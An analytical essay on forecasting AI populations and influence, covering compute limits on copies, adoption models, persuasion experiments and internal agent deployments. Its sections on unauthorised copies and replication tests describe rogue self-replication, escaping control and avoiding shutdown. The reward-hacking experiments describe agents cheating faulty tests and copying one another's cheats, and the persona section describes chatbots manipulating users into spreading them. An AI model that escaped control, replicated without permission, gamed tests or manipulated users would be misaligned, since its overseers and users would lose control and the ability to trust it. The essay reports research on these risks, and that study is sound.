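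These racks provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. If the remaining chips worked equally well, the whole stock could run between 36 million and 1.4 billion copies. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the stock totaled over 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an older Nvidia chip, and needed over 10 gigawatts of power. That is between 7 and 280 watts per copy. The true number of copies would be lower because older chips are less efficient and many chips are used for training models.

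Li and Bye look further ahead, to all the hardware that manufacturers could produce from 2025 to 2027. They infer the amount from shipments of the scarce memory chips this hardware requires. They expect it to support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Running day and night, the agents using the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. This implies about 33 million to 167 million agents, if an employee works 40 of the 168 hours in a week.

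### Growth after the machines are full

Suppose one copy starts with all the racks in the example to itself, and the number of copies doubles every hour. It reaches 570 million in about 29 hours. If each doubling took a day instead, it would take 29 days. After that, the number can grow only if more compute becomes accessible or each copy needs less of it:

growth rate of copies = growth rate of accessible compute − growth rate of compute per copy.

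Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the compute needed per agent fell by about 43%. On a logarithmic scale, more computing power accounts for five-eighths of the growth in capacity, and the fall in compute per agent accounts for the rest. At that pace, capacity doubles every five and a half months. Epoch AI had earlier forecast growth of 3.4-fold a year for Kimi, which gives a doubling time of nearly seven months.

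Even this limit rises far faster than any human population. The Amish population, for example, takes about 21 years to double. Epoch AI makes the same comparison in an article on digital workers, pointing out that companies can double the number of AI chips each year, which nobody can do with the human population.

However, growth in compute has already slowed. Epoch AI reports that the world's stock tripled in 2025, but that the amount added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to the same rate.

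The speed of copying makes surprisingly little difference in the long run. Let N be the number of copies, K the number that accessible machines can support, and r the rate at which copies multiply when there is plenty of room:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

If K grows at a rate g, N settles at a fraction 1 − g/r of K. For copies that double every five days, r is about 51 a year. With the 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity, g is about 1.5, so copies fill 97% of capacity. Hourly doubling would raise this to almost 100%. A forecast for a year ahead should therefore concentrate on K, which depends heavily on who is running the copies.

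### Copies run by the developer

A developer needs no one's permission to copy its own model, so the number of copies it can run is limited by the compute it owns or rents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, about a ninth of the world's stock. By the conversion used above, the 2025 fleet could run between 4 million and 160 million copies of Kimi if OpenAI used it for nothing else. But OpenAI also needs it for research, training and serving about a billion users.

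Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Much of this growth comes from getting a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot continue forever.

One use of compute can grow faster than the whole fleet by displacing other uses. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. If that use began at a thousandth of the fleet, and the fleet stayed the same size, monthly doubling would fill it in ten months. Two years of monthly doubling would be a 17-million-fold increase, so a forecaster can learn very little from the early growth rate about where the use will stop.

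### Copies that customers pay for

When customers pay for copies, their budgets determine how much compute the copies can use. Epoch AI's figures imply that coding work with Kimi costs about $12 per million tokens written, including the cost of reading the files. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second nonstop produces about 3 million tokens a day, so it costs about $36 a day, or $13,000 a year.

Customers may not want as many copies as the machines can run. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the hardware made by 2027 served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices would then have to fall, or some of the machines would go unused.

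In an earlier article, Epoch AI predicted a shortage instead. It estimated that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and was growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply. If demand started at 1 billion tokens a second and capacity at 6 billion, demand would overtake capacity in about 20 months.

The revenue figures are a better guide than token counts to how many copies people will pay for, because token counts include free services such as Google's search summaries and do not distinguish small models from large ones. But revenue depends on today's prices, and cheaper copies could attract many more customers. How quickly people and firms adopt AI is a separate question from how many copies the hardware can support.

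AI prices are hard to measure. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that they fall by about half each year after adjusting for model quality. Epoch AI reports that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level. Yet Zhu finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, because newer models "reason" at length and use more tokens. A forecaster who considers only the falling price of tokens will overestimate how much more work a fixed budget can buy.

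### Copies running without permission

A model could also spread without the consent of its developer or the machines' owners. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for this in 2023. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, its 2024 analysis (reproduced by Longterm Wiki), describes a sequence in which copies escape human control, earn money, use it to buy more compute and avoid shutdown.

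METR estimated that 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $2 an hour each, $300 million a year would rent about 17,000 H100-equivalents. That is only about 0.1% of the world's stock, but by the earlier conversion it could run between 40,000 and 1.6 million copies of a model like Kimi.

Detection might not reliably limit the spread of AI systems. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thinks authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of machines. If so, the AI population could keep growing for as long as its income did.

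Competition is a strong reason to expect a smaller population. If a copy costs $36 a day to run and earns $54, it covers its own cost and half the cost of another copy, so the population grows. But as more copies do the same work, each earns less, and growth stops when earnings fall to $36. Law-abiding companies can run newer models for the same customers, often more cheaply because they use large, efficient data centres. Rogue copies would then have to rely on work that those companies refuse to do, and criminals with their own AI systems would compete for that work too.

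The concentrated ownership of compute also limits rogue copies. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of it at the end of 2025. It also estimates, in *AI chips*, that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If these companies and the two countries' governments acted together, they could deny rogue copies most of the world's best hardware, though the copies might still get the small amount that a few hundred million dollars would rent.

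METR has not ruled out rogue replication, but it has given a specific test threshold for the threat lower priority than tests of general autonomy and the ability to adapt. A model that could support itself for months without help would need those broader abilities, and they would make it dangerous in other ways.

Unauthorised copies could also run inside an AI company, where the machines are already paid for. A 2026 METR report found that current models could start small deployments of this kind, according to a podcast episode by Wiblin. How fast these copies spread would then depend much less on income than on how closely the company monitors its machines.

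### What replication tests have found

*RepliBench* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, defines autonomous replication as a system's ability to create copies of itself that can replicate across the internet. The accompanying paper of the same name divides this into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on other machines, and staying there for long periods. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks. The models succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly, but did not yet pose a credible threat.

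In the third quarter of 2025, the AI Security Institute found that the best models did well at obtaining money and compute but poorly at the later stages of self-replication. It cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or would try to unprompted.

Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, required a new copy to work and to persist across different computing environments. They found significant obstacles to this, including models' failure to keep track of earlier information. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) examines whether agents are inclined to copy themselves, as well as whether they can. It gives them ordinary operational tasks, such as balancing the load on a group of servers, and records whether they copy themselves. An agent might do so simply because more copies would get the job done, not because it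 aims to spread.

In tests by Palisade Research, the success rate of leading models at copying themselves to other computers reached 81% in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier (Basckeira, 2026, *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks. Here's What the Data Actually Shows*).

The newest evaluation, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), examined self-replication on cheap internet-connected devices. Zhou and Freeman, both Anthropic researchers, found that models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match this performance by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

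Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests were simplified by leaving out some security steps. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show a model reproducing itself on such devices. This is a fair objection to calling the result self-replication, but a weaker reason to expect small models to remain incapable of it, given how quickly scores have risen.

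Cheap devices would increase the amount of accessible compute, but only for small models. At half a byte per weight, a model with 30 billion weights needs 15 GB, compared with Kimi's 500 GB. A model small enough to spread to the most machines would therefore be far less capable than the best models in data centres.

Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double in a matter of days. If the doubling time were five days, the number of copies would grow at about 14% a day while most vulnerable devices had no copy yet. The ceiling formula for groups that lose members also applies. If owners cleared 7% of the affected devices a day, and those devices stayed vulnerable, the copies would level off at about half of the vulnerable devices. If owners cleared more than 14% a day, the copies would die out. A slow replicator is therefore much easier to contain than one that doubles every hour, even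 though both would fill nearly all the vulnerable devices if nobody removed the copies.

### How copies differ from children

A child takes about two decades to become a parent, but a copy of an AI system can do everything the original can, including copying itself, as soon as it starts. The generation formula would therefore give growth rates of thousands of percent a day, which no supply of machines could sustain. Training a model takes months, but the developer has to do it only once, however many copies it later runs.

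Copies of an AI system are also nearly perfect. Children may leave their parents' group, but a computer can check that every weight in a copy matches the original. Copies with identical weights can still behave differently, since one customer may instruct a model to write advertisements while another uses it to detect misleading ones. It would then be a mistake to count a hundred million copies as one group with one influence. However, the copies share the model's flaws and habits, which could affect all of them at once.

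The owner's control over the copies has no counterpart in human populations. A developer that runs all the copies of its model can retrain it and replace every copy within days, while no church can change all its members' beliefs that quickly. The developer can also switch every copy off and restart them later, so the population could fall from a hundred million to zero in an afternoon and recover by the next morning. A population of copies therefore has none of the momentum of a young human population like the Haredim.

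A developer no longer controls every copy of a model once other people have the weights. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K2.6, can release a better version or stop running the old one on its own machines, but it can't retrain or switch off the copies that others have downloaded.

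## Estimating how fast AI influence spreads through adopters

A running copy of an AI system has influence only when a person, a firm or another AI agent uses its output. Adopters can give a system very different amounts of influence. An accountant might use a chatbot to tidy her emails, later let it decide which invoices look suspicious, and eventually urge her colleagues to trust it. Using a system, relying on its judgement and promoting it to others spread at different speeds. A firm can give ten thousand employees access to a chatbot in a day, but they may take years to trust it with decisions, and many will never recommend it to anyone.

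### The Bass model

Marketing researchers often forecast the adoption of a new product with Frank Bass's model. Let A be the number of current adopters and M the number of people who could ever adopt. Then

dA/dt = (a + b·A/M)(M − A).

Here a is the yearly rate at which people adopt without anyone's example, perhaps because an assistant comes with their phone. The coefficient b sets the rate of adoption through others, such as a colleague who shows how she uses her assistant. Dividing by M and writing p for A/M gives dp/dt = a(1 − p) + bp(1 − p), which is the share equation with j = a, β = b and no departures.

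In an invented example with a = 0.02 and b = 0.4, a product reaches half its potential adopters in 7.4 years. Doubling a shortens this to 5.6 years, and doubling b instead shortens it to 4.6. As with a logistic curve, the ceiling, M, is hard to estimate from early growth.

### Users, employees and firms

The two largest AI services each have at least a billion users. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, OpenAI's ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by December, of whom over 100 million pay. Google's Gemini app gained 350 million monthly users in a year to pass 1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Adding these totals would count many people twice, and the Gemini total counts someone who opens the app once a month the same as someone who uses it all day.

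Growth has also been uneven. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) dates the 1 billion mark to the end of July, so OpenAI gained about 100 million users in five months and another 200 million in the next four. OpenAI would add 240 million users in a year at the first rate and 600 million at the second.

Surveys of employees suit the Bass model better, because the size of the whole population is known. The polling company Gallup regularly asks US employees how often they use AI at work:

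| Share of US employees who use AI at work | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 40% | 45% | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 19% | 23% | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| Daily | 8% | 10% | 13% | 15% | 16% |

Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the 2025 figures, and Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* gives those for the first quarter of 2026. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) covers the second quarter, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* covers the third.

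Between August 2025 and August 2026, total use rose from 45% to 53%. Very different Bass models fit that rise equally well:

| Employees who could ever adopt (M) | How they adopt | Users in August 2027 | Users in August 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Without contact (a = 0.16, b = 0) | 60% | 75% |
| 100% | Through others (a = 0, b = 0.32) | 61% | 80% |
| 60% | Without contact (a = 0.76, b = 0) | 57% | 60% |
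| 60% | Through others (a = 0, b = 0.93) | 57% | 60% |

The ceiling affects total use far more than the route does. A ceiling of 60% is conceivable because many jobs involve little writing or computing. Gallup's next August survey should help settle the question, since its earlier surveys reached about 23,000 employees, enough to distinguish 57% from 60%.

The route by which people adopt AI matters much more for daily use. Daily users rose from 10% to 16% of employees in the same year. Assuming everyone could eventually become a daily user, daily use would reach half of employees in late 2029 if adoption came entirely through others, or in early 2034 if it came entirely without contact. Total use reached half in February 2026, so daily use would lag behind it by between three and a half and eight years.

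Managers complicate the distinction between a and b. Gallup finds that in organisations that have adopted AI, employees whose managers actively support it are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. One manager can influence a whole team, much like the teachers in Boyd and Richerson's models. But managers may be more supportive where AI is more useful, so the figure probably overstates their influence.

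A smaller share of firms than of employees use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, while 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) charts the Bureau's figures up to October, when 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. Large firms each employ many more people, which helps explain why 49% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had adopted AI.

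Firms' plans have so far predicted adoption well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned early in 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June matched this. Longer comparisons are difficult because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" to asking about AI used in any business function. Since October 2026, after an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead, which could change the answers again.

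### Why decisions change more slowly than user counts

Suppose Gallup's daily users consult AI on all 250 working days of the year, the next 16% of employees on 150 days, and the remaining 21% once a month. AI would then play some part in about 27% of employees' working days. If another 10% of employees began using it once a month, the share of employees who use AI would rise from 53% to 63%, but the share of working days would rise by only half a percentage point. If they used it daily instead, the share of working days would rise by ten points.

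AI's share of work is even smaller when measured in hours. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports survey estimates that 45.2% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of working hours. If people made decisions evenly throughout the day and followed AI's judgement in a third of the hours they used it, AI would determine about 2% of decisions at work.

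The one-third figure is a guess, because usage figures do not measure how often people act on a system's advice. The tasks people use AI for suggest that many still make the decisions themselves. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) finds that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in mental effort. But people who stop searching may let the AI choose which facts they see before they decide.

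*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, far more than in the Census data, but executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

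Hours of use can also understate influence. An executive who spends ten minutes asking a chatbot which factory to close may affect more people than a thousand employees who use it all day to correct their spelling. When a bank uses AI to screen loan applications, the AI affects every applicant, including those who have never used it. A forecaster should therefore separately count important decisions such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis, and ask how often people overrule the system in each.

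### How far a conversation changes people's minds

Experiments on persuasion measure influence more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, models told only to be as persuasive as they could shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6.

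A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, and training a model with ten times the compute added about 1.6 points. Teaching a small, freely available model to pick its most persuasive replies raised its effect from about six points to nine, matching a far larger commercial model. It is therefore unlikely that only a few companies will have persuasive AI. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

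*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, researched the issues and competed for cash prizes, and they shifted opinion by 8.3 points. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Its advantage over debaters who had also trained against it disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. AI seems to persuade largely by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

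The effects fade, though not completely. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If opinions had kept reverting as quickly as in the first month of the earlier study, almost none of AI's effect would have been left. Part of the change therefore seems to fade within weeks while a small part lasts, though the two studies used different models.

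Regular conversations could have a larger lasting effect. Suppose 40% of an effect survives each month and the effects of separate conversations add up. For someone who has one conversation a month, the effect remaining just before each new conversation will eventually level off at two-thirds of a single conversation's initial effect (0.4/0.6). That is probably too high, since people will have heard many of the arguments before. But it shows why the number of frequent users matters more for influence than the number of people who have ever tried a chatbot.

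Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested 14,779 people and found that AI could persuade them to sign real petitions and donate money. But its effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated, so a forecaster cannot estimate one from the other. AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

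These conditions are unusually favourable for persuasion. Participants had agreed to take part in a study, and their conversations with human and AI persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes. Outside an experiment, many people would ignore the message or stop reading. The researchers also chose which side the AI argued for, so the results show how much influence an AI system could give to whoever instructs it. A developer could also gain influence by deciding which positions its models will defend.

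### Users who spread a persona's messages

Some users promote an AI system's messages. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, for people whose chatbots had taken on a distinctive persona. Lopez calls these "Spiral Personas" because spirals often recur as a theme. Lopez says the personas persuade users to promote the personas' interests, which includes "awakening" similar personas in other people's chats. Lopez considers most cases parasitic but many of them fairly harmless, and describes psychosis as the exception.

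The recurring themes are reasonable evidence that the pattern exists but much weaker evidence that it spreads from person to person, because one model might produce similar text for many users who have never seen each other's posts. In the Bass model, those cases would count toward a rather than b. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether new promoters had read earlier posts before their own chatbots began producing text about spirals.

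Lopez also searched specifically for such accounts, so the results cannot show how common they are or whether each promoter recruits more than one other promoter. Even 10,000 promoters would be fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes what appears to be the same search, so it adds no independent evidence.

A reader commenting on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that users may believe they are helping fellow sentient beings, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism instead of the result of parasitism. The difference affects how long they would continue, because altruists might stop if they came to doubt that the persona was sentient, while people who depend on it emotionally might not. The follow-up post *Persona Parasitology* points out that writers had mainly used the idea of parasitism to describe the personas and had not worked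 out what it predicts.

Users have also campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o in service. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an opinion post written with AI assistance, describes this "Keep4o" movement. It also claims that some users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words, and that people who tested an excessively flattering version came back more often. One opinion post is poor evidence for these claims. If flattery does raise retention, it could increase a system's influence even if its users never recruit anybody.

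### AI agents that copy one another

AI agents can also influence each other without any person choosing to adopt anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

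When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Conformity cannot explain this, because one example was often enough to produce the effect. Among agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%.

Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, 59 also cheated. Other agents can still read the record of a rejected cheat and learn how to pass the faulty test.

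Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid instructed one agent to always cheat, and 64 always submitted honest work. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, so the odds of cheating grew by about half each round. At the rate Stark estimated for early Christianity, growth by half takes 12 years. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

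The planted cheater had six neighbours, at most 3% of the agents that could choose, so it cannot have directly caused most of the early cheating. Some agents must have started cheating independently. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail without cheating.

The habit spread quickly but did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had come with no examples. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, where nobody had marked any cheat as accepted, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

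Warnings reduced cheating more than rejection did. In the networks, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In small teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent, and only two after a second warning.

Susceptibility also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may change with the task.

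The experiments are strong evidence that agents can pick up bad behaviour from each other, because Vaid varied what the agents saw and kept everything else the same. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and agents that can succeed honestly have less reason to copy a cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments.

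### Influence that people hand over willingly

People could also lose influence to AI systems that follow the rules. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that incremental AI development could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government, and eventually cause an existential catastrophe. They think existing trends and incentives could lead to this without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI system.

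Competition is one way AI influence could spread. A company that lets AI set its prices may undercut a rival that waits for a manager's approval, so the rival lets AI set its prices too. Governments and companies also need people's work, taxes and spending, which gives them a reason to consider people's wishes. That reason weakens if AI does more of the work. Every adopter may agree to each step even if nobody would have chosen the final result.

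In the share equation, competition raises β, because each new adopter increases the disadvantage of not adopting. It also lowers e, the rate at which adopters leave, because a company that returns to slower human decisions may lose customers. If few adopters leave, the ceiling on AI's share of decisions could approach 100%.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or political conflict, for example, could reduce investment in AI or lead voters to restrict it while they still have the power to do so. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that extend current adoption until people have no influence left. It is a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of a partial loss, which might need little further progress if firms gave existing systems more authority.

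Current surveys suggest that any such transfer is at an early stage. Gallup found that only 14% of employees in organisations that have adopted AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. The argument would be stronger if organisations that had handed decisions to AI found it too damaging to take them back, and weaker if they regularly took them back.

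## Judging whether copying or recruitment sets the pace for AI

An AI system's influence depends on both the number of running copies and the demand for their work. The system has no influence if nobody consults the copies, or if no machines are free to serve the people who want to.

### One calculation with two limits

Let K be the number of copies that accessible compute can run. Let A be the number of adopters, u the average number of copies each adopter keeps busy, and q the fraction of the copies' work that adopters act on without redoing or overruling it. Then

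influence = q × min(K, A·u).

The number of copies whose work takes effect is the smaller of K and A·u, so a company that lacks customers gains nothing from adding machines. Over time the slower-growing quantity becomes the smaller one, which is why Epoch AI expected a shortage of compute when demand for tokens was outgrowing supply.

The two limits also affect each other. Adopters pay for compute, and more compute can make the service better or cheaper, which attracts more adopters. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, describes this feedback at OpenAI and reports that one of the company's models helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. If OpenAI cut prices by the same 20%, usage would have to rise by more than 25% for revenue to grow (1/0.8 = 1.25).

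Suppose that running 10% more copies lets a company cut its price by 3%, and the lower price brings in 4.5% more use. That extra use allows another, smaller price cut, which brings in a little more use, and so on. The original 10% increase eventually becomes about 18%. If each round brought in more use than the one before, growth would speed up until the company ran out of machines or customers.

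OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Revenue stayed close to $10 billion per gigawatt. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, concludes that more compute would have brought faster adoption. But the figures would look the same if demand had set the pace and OpenAI had bought compute to match. Friar also says that the company commits capital in stages as demand appears. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* likewise points out that OpenAI would probably have to scale back its compute plans if it missed its revenue forecasts.

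The main limit on commercial use may have shifted from compute to customers during 2026. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, blamed this growth for a shortage of compute, according to InfoQ's *Code with Claude* (2026). *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic was handing back rented chips and SpaceX had cut its rent for recent Nvidia chips by about 29%. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden oversupply. These reports suggest that customers have become the limit, though Anthropic may have found cheaper chips elsewhere.

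### Three invented scenarios

The numbers in this table are illustrations, chosen to show how the limit can differ.

| Scenario | Copies the machines can run (K) | Copies that adopters keep busy (A·u) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | 10 million | 4 million | Customers |
| Unauthorised population | 20,000 | 100,000 | Compute |
| Developer's internal deployment | 100,000 | 20,000 | Staff time |

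If two million businesses each keep two copies of a commercial AI product busy and act on a quarter of the work, the product has as much influence as one million copies whose work is all acted on. Doubling the number of machines would not change this, because each business would still use only two copies. If the businesses acted on half the work, the product's influence would double with no new copies.

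In *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*, Estrada (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief has described a "mismatch" between what AI can do and the value companies get from it. This is consistent with a market that has too few customers who know how to use the product. But use per customer can grow. OpenAI found that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. If OpenAI counted only people who kept using ChatGPT, this figure overstates the growth.

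Even heavy business use may involve fewer than a million AI copies running at once. OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* reports that software developers' and companies' programs were sending more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its systems. If that total includes 8 to 128 tokens read for each one written, it is equivalent to 55,000 to 800,000 copies, each writing 35 tokens a second.

Cheaper models would raise the limit by making more tasks worth paying for. Distrust would lower it. A law requiring a person to decide every loan application would reduce q even if usage kept rising. Automated firms could raise the limit the most, because an AI agent that runs a business can buy other AI services without waiting for a person to form a habit.

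**An unauthorised population.** *AI Agent Economics* (2026) models agents that earn and spend credit for compute. An agent's balance rises when it completes paid work and falls each time it uses a model and with each passing day. The agent stops participating when its balance reaches zero. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets a similar break-even test, in which expected revenue must cover the costs of computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts.

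Suppose 1,000 copies each cost $40 a day to run and earn $44. The $4 surplus pays for a tenth of another copy, so their number grows by 10% a day. If hosting companies close the accounts of 4% of the copies each day, growth falls to 5.6% a day, and the copies fill all 20,000 available places in 55 days. After that, more customers would not increase their number. If the hosts closed more than about 9% of accounts a day, the population would shrink from the start.

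A model that cost half as much to run would raise the daily surplus from $4 to $24 and let the same machines run twice as many copies. But lawful competitors could use the cheaper model too, which would reduce what the copies earn. Identity checks by hosting companies are a more dependable limit on copying. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that an agent with plenty of money still depends on a particular host or account, so closing it can disable the agent. Robots that could build and maintain data centres would eventually remove that dependence.

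The income requirement is also a check on larger forecasts. *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional offshoot of *AI 2027*, has about 100,000 unauthorised copies by November 2026 and later a million. At $40 a day each, 100,000 copies would cost about $1.5 billion a year. Only 70% of the copies try to earn money, so each of those would have to bring in $57 a day. That annual cost is several times what METR thought a 5% share of one kind of email fraud could supply.

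Suppose a developer's management assigns machines to 100,000 copies of an AI system for internal use, which no outsider has to agree to. Each copy produces ten pieces of work a day and waits for a researcher to approve them. A thousand researchers can each check 200 pieces a day, which keeps only 20,000 copies busy. If management lets other AI systems approve nine pieces in ten, the researchers have enough time for 200,000 copies. The machine allocation then becomes the limit, and all 100,000 copies can be busy, five times as many as before.

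Real deployments are already large. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August and 5.7 by November. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, told a conference that he manages tens of thousands of agents on some days, according to Goldman (2026).

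People still slow the work down. Anthropic reports that its agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Even infinitely fast copies would shorten a session by only about a fifth, while removing the wait would make it about five times as fast. Removing the wait would increase total output by less than that, because one person can keep many sessions going at once.

Compute is scarce inside these companies as well. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers moved other models onto the machines, offsetting about 85% of the fall. A rule that covers one model may therefore do little to reduce the total number of copies. Requiring human approval for large training runs would affect all models, as would a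 fall in sales, since customers and investors ultimately pay for the machines.

### Many copies or gradual delegation

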